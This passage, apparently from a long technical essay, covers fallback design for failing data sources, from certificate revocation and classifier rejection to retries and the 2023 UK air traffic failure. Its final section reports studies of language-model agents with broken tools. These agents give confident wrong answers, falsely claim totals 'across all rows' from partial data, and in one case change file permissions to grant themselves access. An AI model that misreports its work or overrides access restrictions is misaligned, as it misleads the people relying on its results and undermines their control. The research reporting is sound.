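Hard fail would have blocked many legitimate websites. By the end of 2024, one authority, Let's Encrypt, was answering about 12 billion OCSP requests a day. If one in 1,000 had failed, hard fail would have blocked about 12 million connections a day. On hotel Wi-Fi, a guest can't reach the authority's server until she has logged in, so a browser using hard fail might refuse to open the login page.

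Soft fail keeps these sites working but gives little protection against an attack. Ristić points out that an attacker with a stolen certificate who controls the victim's connection can also block the query, so the check fails when the user needs it. Chrome turned off OCSP in 2012, and Edge followed Chrome's approach in 2018. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) gives the reasons: the checks could take from tens of milliseconds to tens of seconds, they revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited, and they were too unreliable for hard fail and "useless against most threats" with soft fail.

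One proposal let each website choose whether to fail open or closed. With a method called stapling, the site fetches a recent signed statement from the authority and attaches it to the connection, so the browser doesn't have to contact the authority. From 2015, a site could also get a "Must-Staple" certificate, which is valid only with such a statement. A bank could have chosen to fail closed while a personal blog failed open. Firefox supported this, but Chrome and Safari didn't. Ristić thinks this may have been partly because popular web servers handled stapling badly.

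Mozilla eventually removed the need for Firefox to query a certificate authority during a connection. In August 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* described how Firefox keeps a compressed list of all revoked certificates on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours. The list requires about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, compared with 300 megabytes for the authorities' original lists. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop using OCSP for the most basic kind of certificate in Firefox 142. OCSP queries had typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. Chrome also keeps a local list, but according to Mozilla it contains only about 1% of revocations.

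With a local list, the system has a slightly old answer instead of none. The answer's age matters less than it seems, because OCSP answers weren't fresh either. Ristić checked several authorities and found that their answers stayed valid for about seven days.

In *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (2025), Ristić suggests that Let's Encrypt's decision to end OCSP in 2025 may have pushed Mozilla to finish its list. Browsers without a good substitute for OCSP could lose the revocation check. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that Safari didn't block a test site with a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate after the change, while Chrome and Firefox usually did. One person's test doesn't establish the cause, but a Safari user would have seen no sign of a problem.

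The certificate authorities are also trying to make revocation less important. In January 2025 Let's Encrypt was preparing to offer certificates that last six days. A thief can't use one for much longer than an old OCSP response would have allowed, and the browser only has to read the expiry date in the certificate.

### Classifiers that reject their own answers

Most classifiers return their best guess for every input, so a designer who wants to refer uncertain cases has to add a way to withhold those guesses. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine designs for this. Some check the input before the classifier runs, some check how confident the output is, and a "safety wrapper" does both. Others try several classifiers in turn until one is confident, or combine their votes.

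To test how the designs handled unfamiliar inputs, the researchers took three datasets of machine and network records and left some kinds of attack or fault out of the training data, so that these appeared only in the test. The table gives the results for a random forest with a safety wrapper.

| Task | Errors without rejection | Errors with rejection | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong |
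|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Detecting leaks in a metro system | 12.6% | almost 0% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Detecting software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

The metro result is close to ideal because the wrapper rejected nearly all the wrong answers and almost no correct ones. On network attacks, the wrapper removed about 980 errors per 10,000 cases but also rejected about 1,250 correct answers.

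Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad handling a rejection is compared with an error, and the last column gives the break-even point. If 44% of rejected answers are wrong, each rejection prevents 0.44 errors on average, so rejecting them is worthwhile if handling a rejection is less than 44% as bad as an error. On the metro data, it is worthwhile even if a rejection is almost as bad as an error.

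Checking only the output's confidence, the closest of these designs to Chow's rule, worked much less reliably. The researchers rejected any answer with a probability below 80%. On the network data, a decision tree gave every answer a probability of 100%, so the check rejected nothing and the error rate stayed at 12.3%. The random forest's result was almost the same. For logistic regression, the check reduced the error rate from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62% of all answers. The researchers conclude that designers must adjust the threshold for each classifier. No threshold would have helped the decision tree, because it gave right and wrong answers the same probability.

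Rejection can occasionally make a classifier more accurate, although Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues had assumed in an earlier *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* paper that it never would. In the later experiments, a second model received the answers of several classifiers, including their rejections, and learned that a rejection often meant an attack or a fault. Its accuracy on the metro data was nearly perfect. This works only with two categories, where the model can put a suspicious case in the "fault" category.

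These tests used complete but unfamiliar inputs. None removed a data source, so they did not reproduce failures such as a failed watch-list lookup being recorded as a zero. They are better evidence of the drawbacks of rejection than of how well it would work in an outage.

The rest of the system also needs a safe response to a rejection. Khokhar and colleagues explain that a railway can treat a component that stops responding as broken and stop the equipment. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need a way for it to keep flying without the component's output.

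### Recording that a check didn't run

A screening program that can return only "allow" or "block" must report every failure as one of those decisions. It needs a third value, "cannot be determined", so that the next program can apply a rule designed for that case. The third value shouldn't be a number, because a rule may compare it with a threshold, as happened with Cloudflare's zeros.

A third value isn't enough by itself, because the bank will often decide a case even though a check is missing. For example, it releases unflagged payments whether or not the watch list is working. So the program should record its decision and the checks it completed separately. For a flagged payment during the outage, the record might show a risk of 7.5%, the action "refer" and the note "watch list not searched, timeout". The reviewer then knows to search the list by hand instead of assuming that the program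 searched it and found nothing.

Model Armor has a good format for this when a developer calls it directly. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference describes one field for whether any filter found a match and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. Each filter's result shows whether the filter ran or the service skipped it, and can include a reason. One filter has a field to warn that its list of findings may be incomplete. But the main field has only two values in use, "match found" and "no match found", so a developer who reads only that field can't tell a clean message from one that no filter checked.

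Less of this information is available when Google's platform calls the filter automatically. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes testing tools, warns that a normal reply doesn't prove the filter ran. It recommends turning on logs and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

The bank can also use the marks to correct its decisions later. When the watch list comes back, the program can find and check every payment it released without a search. For one hour of the outage, that means checking 8,930 unflagged payments against the list, which would produce about 30 hits, 12 of them bad. The bank may still be able to recover some of the money or stop the next payment to the same person.

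## Which fallbacks work, and which make matters worse?

When the watch list is down, the bank's cheapest policy using only the inputs that still work is to refer flagged payments to reviewers. This costs about 6,300 an hour instead of the usual 4,100. A fallback such as an older copy of the list can recover much of the difference, but using a fallback badly can cost more than having no list at all.

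### Old copies of the data

The simplest fallback is to use the last good copy of the missing data. The bank's program could save the watch list to its own machines every night and search that copy when the live list is unavailable. Cloudflare's engineers ended their outage in a similar way, by going back to an earlier feature file.

A copy of the list lacks any names the list's owners have added since the copy was made. Suppose 5% of the hits on bad payments come from names added in the past day, another 5% from names added the day before, and so on. Of the 60 bad payments an hour that the current list catches, a one-day-old copy misses three and a ten-day-old copy misses 30. The table uses the same costs as before: 100 for a missed bad payment, 5 for a wrongly blocked good one and 4 for a review.

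| What the bank searches | Flagged payments with no match | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Current list | Release | 4,100 |
| Copy one day old | Release | 4,400 |
| Copy ten days old | Release | 7,100 |
| Copy ten days old | Refer | 5,700 |
| Nothing | Refer | 6,300 |

If the program treats the copy as current, then after about a week using it is worse than having no copy. A flagged payment with no match in a ten-day-old copy has a risk of 5.4%, not the 3.1% it would have if the copy were current, so the bank should refer it. Matches in the old copy are still useful, which is why the option in the fourth row costs less than the one in the last.

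The expiry time should therefore apply mainly to "no match" results. With these numbers, the bank should stop releasing flagged payments based on a "no match" once its copy of the list is almost four days old. It can keep releasing unflagged payments however old the copy is, because their risk is only 0.22% even without a list.

Different kinds of data need different age limits. A customer's date of birth doesn't expire, but a count of her payments in the past hour is useless within minutes. A thief who has just stolen her card may make ten payments in quick succession, and the old count would include none of them.

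A local copy of data is most reliable when the program uses it all the time, because the program then doesn't have to switch to a different method during an outage. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the example of the credentials that programs on rented AWS machines use to access other AWS services. AWS sends each machine new credentials in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so the programs keep working if delivery is interrupted. Firefox's local list of revoked certificates works the same way.

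### A second source

The bank could also buy a watch list from a second supplier. As with the two credit bureaus, this helps most if the suppliers fail independently, so they shouldn't rely on the same cloud provider.

The second source's answers must also mean the same thing as the first's. A score of 600 from one credit bureau may mean a different risk than a 600 from another, so the program needs a separate threshold for each. If the second watch list has only half the names that matter, it is about as useful as the ten-day-old copy, and flagged payments without a match still need a review.

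The second source may not be able to handle the extra traffic. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, one group of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. When another group fails, the first receives 1,200. Its servers run out of memory or processing time and start to crash, so the group handles far fewer than 1,000. A supplier that normally gets none of the bank's traffic could fail in the same way if it suddenly received all of it.

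### Simpler models and fixed rules

A second model trained without the watch list gives a flagged payment the correct score of 7.5%. The bank has to retrain that model as often as the main one, give it its own thresholds, and check that it works on the machine where it's stored.

A standby model with a missing file could fail throughout an outage without raising an error. Bayizere (2026) describes this kind of failure in *KinyaMed*, a paper on an experimental system that sorts patients' written messages by urgency in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Bayizere loaded a model whose folder lacked the tokenizer, the component that turns words into the numbers a model reads. No error appeared, but the program treated every word as unknown, and the model gave the same default answer to every message, with normal-looking probabilities. Bayizere's test program now checks the size of the vocabulary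 and the share of unknown words.

Fixed rules avoid most of these problems. A rule such as "Hold any payment above 1,000 to a new payee" needs no training or outside data, and anyone at the bank can understand it. It can still be a bad rule, so the bank should measure its errors on past payments, as it would for a model.

### Stand-in decisions

Sometimes another organisation makes the decision. When a shopper pays by card, the card network asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. If the bank's system is offline, the network can answer in its place, which the industry calls stand-in processing.

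Visa's older stand-in service applied fixed rules to all of a bank's cards. In August 2020, Visa announced a version that uses a neural network to predict what the bank would have decided, based on each cardholder's past purchases (Visa, 2020). Visa reported that in a simulation on transactions from the last quarter of 2019, the network matched the banks' decisions 95% of the time on average. Its current product page says "up to 95%", but the footnote cites the same simulation and calls the figure an average. In the 2020 announcement, Visa also said the service could reduce declined payments by up to 50% in some cases, a figure that came from one American bank.

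The 95% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many payments the banks approve. If they approve 95%, a rule that approves everything would also agree with them 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 payments, 500 decisions would differ, and the rate doesn't show how many of those were approvals of stolen cards and how many were refusals of honest customers. A fall in declined payments is good only if fraud doesn't rise much, and Visa's announcement gives no fraud figures.

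The simulation is also limited because Visa could compare decisions only where a bank had made one. Payments during an outage may be different. For example, customers try again after a refusal, and thieves may take advantage of the weaker check.

Stand-in decisions are still in regular use. Marqeta, which processes card payments for other businesses, describes one incident in *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026). On 26 August 2026, its engineers noticed that Visa was deciding payments by stand-in instead of sending them to Marqeta. They suspected a connection fault, and the company declared the incident over about an hour later. Marqeta did not say how many payments were involved or how good the decisions were. It was right to treat the use of a fallback as an incident in itself, because shoppers whose payments go through have no reason to report anything.

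### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A program has to give up on the normal source before it can use a fallback. If it waits too long, one slow source can stop cases that don't even need that source. Google gives an example with 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at 1,000 a second and take a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests stop getting a reply. If the timeout is 100 seconds, those requests would occupy

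50 per second × 100 seconds = 5,000 threads.

There are only 1,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail instead of 5%. With a one-second timeout, the stuck requests would occupy just 50 threads.

A timeout that is too short causes failures. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the limit so that 99.9% of normal replies arrive in time. For the bank, a 0.1% rate would mean about ten payments an hour without a watch-list result on a normal day. The method works badly when nearly all replies take about the same time, because a small slowdown pushes many of them over the limit. One team at Amazon used a limit of about 20 milliseconds and saw timeouts whenever it installed new software, because the first call from each new server also had to set up a secure connection, which took longer than the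 limit.

After a timeout, the program can try again. If attempts fail independently 1% of the time, three in a row will all fail only once in a million times. Retries work well for this kind of random fault, but they make an overload worse. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which the callers send again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing and may eventually crash the server.

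Retries multiply when several programs call one another. Suppose the payment screen asks a customer-profile service, which asks a transaction-history service, which queries a database. If each of these three layers makes up to three attempts, a single payment can produce

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

queries to a database that is already in trouble. Google's example has four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64, and AWS's has three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243. AWS generally recommends retrying at only one layer. In the bank's case that would reduce the 27 queries to three.

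Programs can also wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, which is called exponential backoff. Engineers add a random amount to each wait (jitter) so that programs that failed together don't retry together. Limiting the total number of retries helps too. Google suggests a budget such as 60 retries a minute for each running program, after which further failures return an error without a retry. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's current client software combines growing random delays with a retry quota by default.

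These delays suit a payment that the bank is already holding, but they are little use to a screening system like Trustly's, which has to respond in a fraction of a second and so needs a fallback almost immediately.

Some requests aren't suitable for retries. A request with a mistake in it will fail every time. A watch-list search does no harm if it runs twice, but a repeated instruction to send money might pay the recipient twice, unless the receiving system can detect the repeat. A timeout shows only that no reply came, so the first instruction may have gone through.

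A circuit breaker stops all calls to a source once too many have failed. After a pause, it usually lets a few test calls through and resumes normal calls if they succeed. This keeps the program from wasting time on calls that will fail and gives an overloaded source a chance to recover.

But a circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. If a fifth of watch-list searches fail at random, trying each search up to three times leaves only 0.8% of payments without a result and requires 24% more searches. A breaker set to open at a 10% error rate would leave every payment without a result. AWS says that breakers are hard to test, because they make a system behave in two different ways, and that they can lengthen recovery. It prefers to limit retries. A breaker still seems better than retries when the source is completely down. When a fault affects only one country's records,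 the bank could use a separate breaker for each country.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers "almost never" use fallbacks for critical failures, according to an AWS article. They had a bad experience around 2001, after Amazon's website began to show shipping speeds for every product.

The shipping speeds came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the website's traffic, so the team put a cache (a store of recent answers) on each web server. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and it locked up. The web servers were all waiting for it, so the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with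 no shipping speeds.

AWS argues from cases like this that fallbacks are hard to test, because the conditions that trigger them are hard to reproduce. A test that broke one server's cache would have passed, since the database could easily serve one machine. A fallback can also fail, and it may contain a mistake that nobody discovers for years, by which time the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It starts running when the normal method has already failed, which is the worst time for another problem. If the fallback is more reliable than the normal method, AWS says, the team should ask why it doesn't use the fallback all the time. Amazon usually prefers to put the effort into making the normal method more reliable.

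Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash disagree, arguing that programs should have fallbacks for failed calls because retries can't help when the communication link is down. AWS's own guidance on graceful degradation also recommends old or substitute data for components that can work without the real data.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Amazon's fallback was dangerous because it moved a large amount of traffic to a database that other systems needed. A saved copy of the watch list, or a second model on the same machine, doesn't do that. There is also a good reason not to use a classifier's fallback all the time, since it is less accurate but still better than nothing for an hour.

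The argument about testing applies equally to classifiers. Google warns that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work". AWS's remedy is to run the main method and the fallback continuously and treat both as valid sources, for example by choosing between their answers at random. The bank can do something similar more cheaply by scoring every payment with and without the watch list, acting on the first score and recording the second. This shows every day whether the fallback runs and how often the two scores differ. The bank could also let the fallback decide 1% of payments. This would cost about 22 an hour, because the fallback costs about 2,200 an hour more than the list when it decides every payment.

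Engineers can test whether the program notices an outage and switches over by breaking the source on purpose, which is called fault injection. Scoring payments twice doesn't test this. Amazon's experience suggests that engineers should cut off a single server in some tests and many at once in others. Google also recommends testing with a source that accepts requests but never replies, since a program that handles a refused connection well may still get stuck waiting for a reply.

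Google applies this advice to its search engine. When overloaded, the engine searches a smaller part of its index, as Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains. Google's engineers push groups of servers beyond their rated capacity to check that the results remain acceptable.

### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British airspace stopped working, and so did its backup. The system isn't a classifier, but its failure shows that a backup helps little when it has the same fault as the original.

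The cause was a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, which included an ambiguous three-letter code for a point on the route. According to BTW Media, the software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and this impossible result triggered a critical error. Aviation News Online explains that the main system then went into maintenance mode, which exists to prevent incorrect data from reaching air traffic controllers.

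The backup was in a separate place, with its own power supply and data feeds, so it would probably have kept working through a fire or a power cut at the main site. But it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, received the same flight plan, and stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to process flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the normal automated rate of roughly 700 to 800, according to BTW Media. Controllers kept aircraft safe by severely restricting traffic. Aviation News Online reports that the failure affected about 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled.

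More testing of the switch to the backup wouldn't have prevented this, because the switch worked. Running both systems continuously wouldn't have helped either, unless an equally strange flight plan had arrived earlier. A backup with different software might have kept working, but the operator, NATS, would have had to maintain two sets of software and make sure they produced the same results for ordinary flights.

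Setting aside the one flight plan that caused the error and processing the rest would have caused less disruption. Airport Technology reports that NATS later added filters to do this for flight plans with the same problem, wrote instructions for a faster recovery, and asked the manufacturer for a permanent software change. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, also appointed an independent panel, which made 34 recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*.

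If a malformed payment crashes the classifier screening it, a retry sends the payment to another server, which crashes too. After the second failure, the program should move the payment to a separate queue for a person to review.

### Stopping instead

Some designers choose to have no fallback. An earlier version of KinyaMed sorted patients' messages by keywords whenever no model was available. When Bayizere tested the keyword program on a set of Kinyarwanda messages, it recognised only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. He doesn't give exact rates because he never saved the program that calculated them. No real patient has used the system.

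Bayizere removed the fallback. If the model is missing, can't classify a message or takes too long, KinyaMed now returns an error with instructions for staff to assess the patient themselves, and it records no urgency. He reasons that a wrong answer is worse than none here, because staff won't assess a patient the system has already queued.

He also required that any future keyword rules only raise a patient's urgency, never lower it, and the database rejects any record that breaks this restriction. A missed keyword then leaves the patient no worse off than if the rules didn't exist. The keyword list is empty for now because no clinician has approved one. Cases that the model declines or answers with low confidence go behind "critical" cases in the queue but ahead of "urgent" and "routine" ones.

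A design for controlling a chemical plant is just as strict about outages. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) simulated a column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposes new purity targets, and conventional controllers adjust the flows to meet them. If the call to the language model times out or returns an error, the program stops and marks that cycle as failed, without retrying or switching to another model or provider. Rosenthal chose this partly so that every result would come from exactly the setup he had described.

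His design has a fallback for bad proposals. Before accepting a target, a safety check simulates the next 30 minutes. If the result would break a limit, the program reuses the last target that passed. In one set of runs, this reduced the worst total deviation from the desired purity from 11.46 to 0.77, and the median from 6.40 to about 0.50. A conventional controller scored about 0.38. Reusing the last good target therefore prevented most of the deviation, but didn't fully return the column to the desired purity.

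Stopping works for KinyaMed because nurses can still assess patients, and it may work for the column because separate controllers adjust the flows. It's a poor choice for the bank, which would have to hold every payment, so even using a ten-day-old list is better.

### Returning to normal

When the source comes back, the program shouldn't send it all the traffic at once. Google gives the example of a service that worked at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 won't end the crashes, because most of the servers are down and the few that restart get all the traffic. If 10% of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Restarted servers are also slower at first because their caches are empty. The bank could send 1% of its searches to the live list and the rest to the saved copy, then raise the live share to 10% and finally to 100%.

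A classifier should also wait for a long run of successful searches before it switches back from its fallback. Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed again, so a program that switched back after the first success would have kept moving in and out of its fallback. Google recommends testing in advance whether a system can leave its degraded mode without human help.

An outage also leaves a backlog of payments to recheck. If the live list can handle 12,000 searches an hour and normal traffic uses 10,000, rechecking all 10,000 payments from an hour's outage takes five hours with the spare capacity. If the bank is still holding the 1,070 flagged payments, it should recheck those first, which takes about half an hour, and then check the ones it released. If the database of decisions was down as well, the program needs another record of what to recheck. AWS suggests putting new records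 in a queue until the main database returns.

The bank should also recheck the payments it refused. If it blocked all 1,070 flagged payments during the outage, a search would clear 1,020 of them, and the bank could tell those customers to try again. It should keep the original verdict next to the new one, because the differences show how well the fallback worked. For that comparison, the program should search the list as it was at the time of the payment, since a name added later would make the fallback look worse than it was.

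Records from the outage can also damage the next version of the model. Suppose the program recorded every timeout as "no hit" for seven days, and the bank then trains a model on that month's 30 days of data. A flagged payment with no hit has a risk of 3.1%, but the risk appears to be 4.2% in the training data because a quarter of the records come from the outage and include bad payments that the list would have caught. Because 4.2% is just above the 4% limit for referral, the new model would refer all of these payments even when the list is working, at an extra cost of about 880 an hour.

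The bank should therefore correct the faulty records or leave them out. If it marks the missing results properly, it can use the same records to train the fallback model. It should also keep decisions separate from outcomes. A payment that the program blocked during an outage isn't necessarily a bad one, and a model that learns from such decisions as if they were outcomes will repeat the fallback's mistakes. Visa says its stand-in model keeps learning from transaction and outage data, but it doesn't say whether it separates the model's own decisions from the banks'.

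Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which will soon apply, requires "high-risk" systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. The Act's introductory text uses "fail-safe plans" for mechanisms that safely interrupt a system's operation, so a design that stops and hands over to staff could qualify. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage and credit scoring, but the credit-scoring entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

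These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

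## What does a language model do when its tool fails?

A bank could also use a language model to screen its payments. The model would read the details of a payment as text, look up whatever else it needs, and answer "release", "hold" or "refer". The model can't search the watch list itself, so it writes a request, and the harness, the ordinary program around the model, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the whole conversation again and either makes another request or gives its verdict.

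Unlike logistic regression, whose formula couldn't represent an unknown result, a language model can read the words "search timed out" and refer the payment. But as Woo, Conde and Reviriego explain in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a failed call reaches the model only as text in the conversation. If the search returns the first page of possible matches without showing that there are more pages, the text looks just like a complete result.

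Errors can also start with the model's own request. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples involving a question about Australia. In one, the tool accepted only abbreviations for regions and the model wrote "Australia", so the call failed. In the other, the model wrote "US". The tool accepts this as valid and returns data about the wrong country, which the model may then use in its next request.

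### Partial results and invented answers

Kaynar and colleagues tested how models cope with broken tools in a small computer system with real files, databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks, which needed at least two tool calls in the simplest case and at least seven in the longest, and made one tool fail in one of nine ways. Some faults cleared on about half of the retries and others were permanent, but every task had a second route to the right answer. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a fault, and the researchers compared each final answer with the correct one.

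| Model | Confidently wrong | Correct | Reported a failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |

Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek, but it gave a confident wrong answer more than three times as often. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

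In one run, an agent had to find a company's total revenue, which was $48,750. Its tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The words "across all rows" were false, but nothing in the answer would cause a program that received it to reject it.

Incomplete data produced the most wrong answers for every model. When a tool returned only part of its data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer and 22.2% in an honest report or no result. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% ended in a confident wrong answer and 78.1% in an honest report or no result. When a web server required a login, the share ending in an honest report or no result was lower, at 53.4%, partly because models more often found another route. The 38.3% for incomplete data is probably too low, because the fault changed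 nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the full result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues then kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Models gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. The smallest model did badly in all conditions, giving confident wrong answers in 37% of runs after a partial result and 33% after a refusal.

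Across all the permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once gave confident wrong answers in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times. The first group includes the runs with partial or garbled data, where the call appeared to succeed and so gave the agent no visible failure to retry. In 91% of those runs, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts bad data as valid when it first arrives and bases its answer on it. These results don't prove that more retries would help. A clear refusal from the tool probably encourages both retries and honest reports, and in this test, repeating a call that had returned a partial result only produced another partial result.

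The researchers also added a monitor, a stronger language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that could send the agent corrections after an error appeared. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked that at least one of its main figures appeared in a tool's output and recalculated simple totals. An earlier version of this check asked the stronger model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

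With the final version of the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less with partial data, where wrong answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because it acts only after an error and none appeared. The code wouldn't catch the revenue mistake either, since the rows the agent received do add up to 32,000.

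The honest response to a refusal depends partly on the harness. The test normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers removed that restriction, DeepSeek's success rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could give itself access. Changing the permissions is a useful repair if they were set by mistake. But in a bank, somebody may have restricted the file deliberately, and the harness should prevent the model from overriding that decision.

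### Do models notice a wrong value?

Kraishan measured an earlier step, whether an agent reacts to a bad result at all. He ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as booking travel, trading shares and controlling a vehicle, for a total of 1,920 trials. Most trials included one fault, after which the tools worked normally again. His program produced plausible wrong values by, for example, changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate language model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, read the agent's next words and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human reader's in 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

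Agents treated explicit errors as problems in about 91% of trials, plausible wrong values in 59%, and correct results in 27%. The explicit errors were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Each requires a different response, but agents detected them at rates within half a percentage point of one another. This suggests that the models were mainly reacting to the error message. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as how much fuel a car's tank can hold.

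The 27% rate of objections to correct results matters in practice because most tool results are correct. If one result in 100 were wrong and these rates held, then in 10,000 results an agent would object to 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 2% of its objections would concern a wrong value. A bank that sent every such payment to a reviewer would soon have more payments to review than its reviewers could handle.

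Another of Kraishan's measures would miss most of the harm that wrong values do to a classifier. He checked whether each trial ended with the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' behaviour varies, and runs with a wrong value matched almost as often, at 60.4%. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced the figure, to 39.9%. When an agent only reads a wrong value, the error affects its report, which for a classifier is the verdict, and not the state of the environment.

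Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, and Kraishan paired each with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they recovered.

Kaynar and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they stopped their agents from writing out reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the agents had received partial data. But the two experiments measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues changed the instructions for the same models and graded the final answers, while Kraishan compared different models and judged what they wrote after the fault. A reasoning model might allow for a suspicious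 value without mentioning it, and Kraishan's method would count that as a failure to notice. A bank choosing between two models should therefore test both with broken tools, because a label such as "reasoning" doesn't show which is safer.

### Does it help to ask the model to check?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In an early experiment, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a deliberately faulty calculator, among other tools. According to Kraishan's summary, a short warning that the tool might be wrong improved detection of errors.

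Kraishan added a similar line to the prompt for two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for one model and 2.5 for the other, which could easily be chance. For wrong values alone, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference from the 2024 experiment, in which the models had to accept or reject a single output, while his agents were in the middle of a longer plan.

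Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that hadn't come from a tool. This instruction reduced the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file. When a tool returned only partial data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. The agent in the revenue example obeyed the instruction in a sense, since every number it added came from a tool, but it would have needed to know that rows were missing in order to report them.

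### How common are silent failures in real tools?

The researchers in these experiments broke the tools themselves. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested whether real tools fail silently. They sent queries to 15 public APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another) that scientists use. In these queries, they made mistakes that a programmer or language model might make, such as writing "organism=human" when the database expected a different form.

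Five of the APIs rejected a wrong filter name with an error. The other ten ignored it at least once and counted all the records, with the normal success code and no warning. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds and their effects, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct number. Three APIs also ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo. When the researchers asked for more records per page than an API allowed, six of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter page without an error. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one of these ways.

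Language-model systems usually have a program called a wrapper between the model and the API. It translates requests and selects which parts of a reply to pass on. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited this whole chain in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to biology databases. They used a language model to find likely mismatches between documentation and code, ran test queries, and checked 198 cases by hand across 15 databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper.

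ClinVar, for example, collects laboratories' opinions on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Its API marks which opinions count towards the overall classification, but the wrapper dropped that mark, so the language model couldn't identify those opinions. In another case, a database returned a blank for the organism described by a metabolic model, although the database's website showed it.

The language model introduced only a few of the failures itself. One concerned a score that expresses statistical significance as

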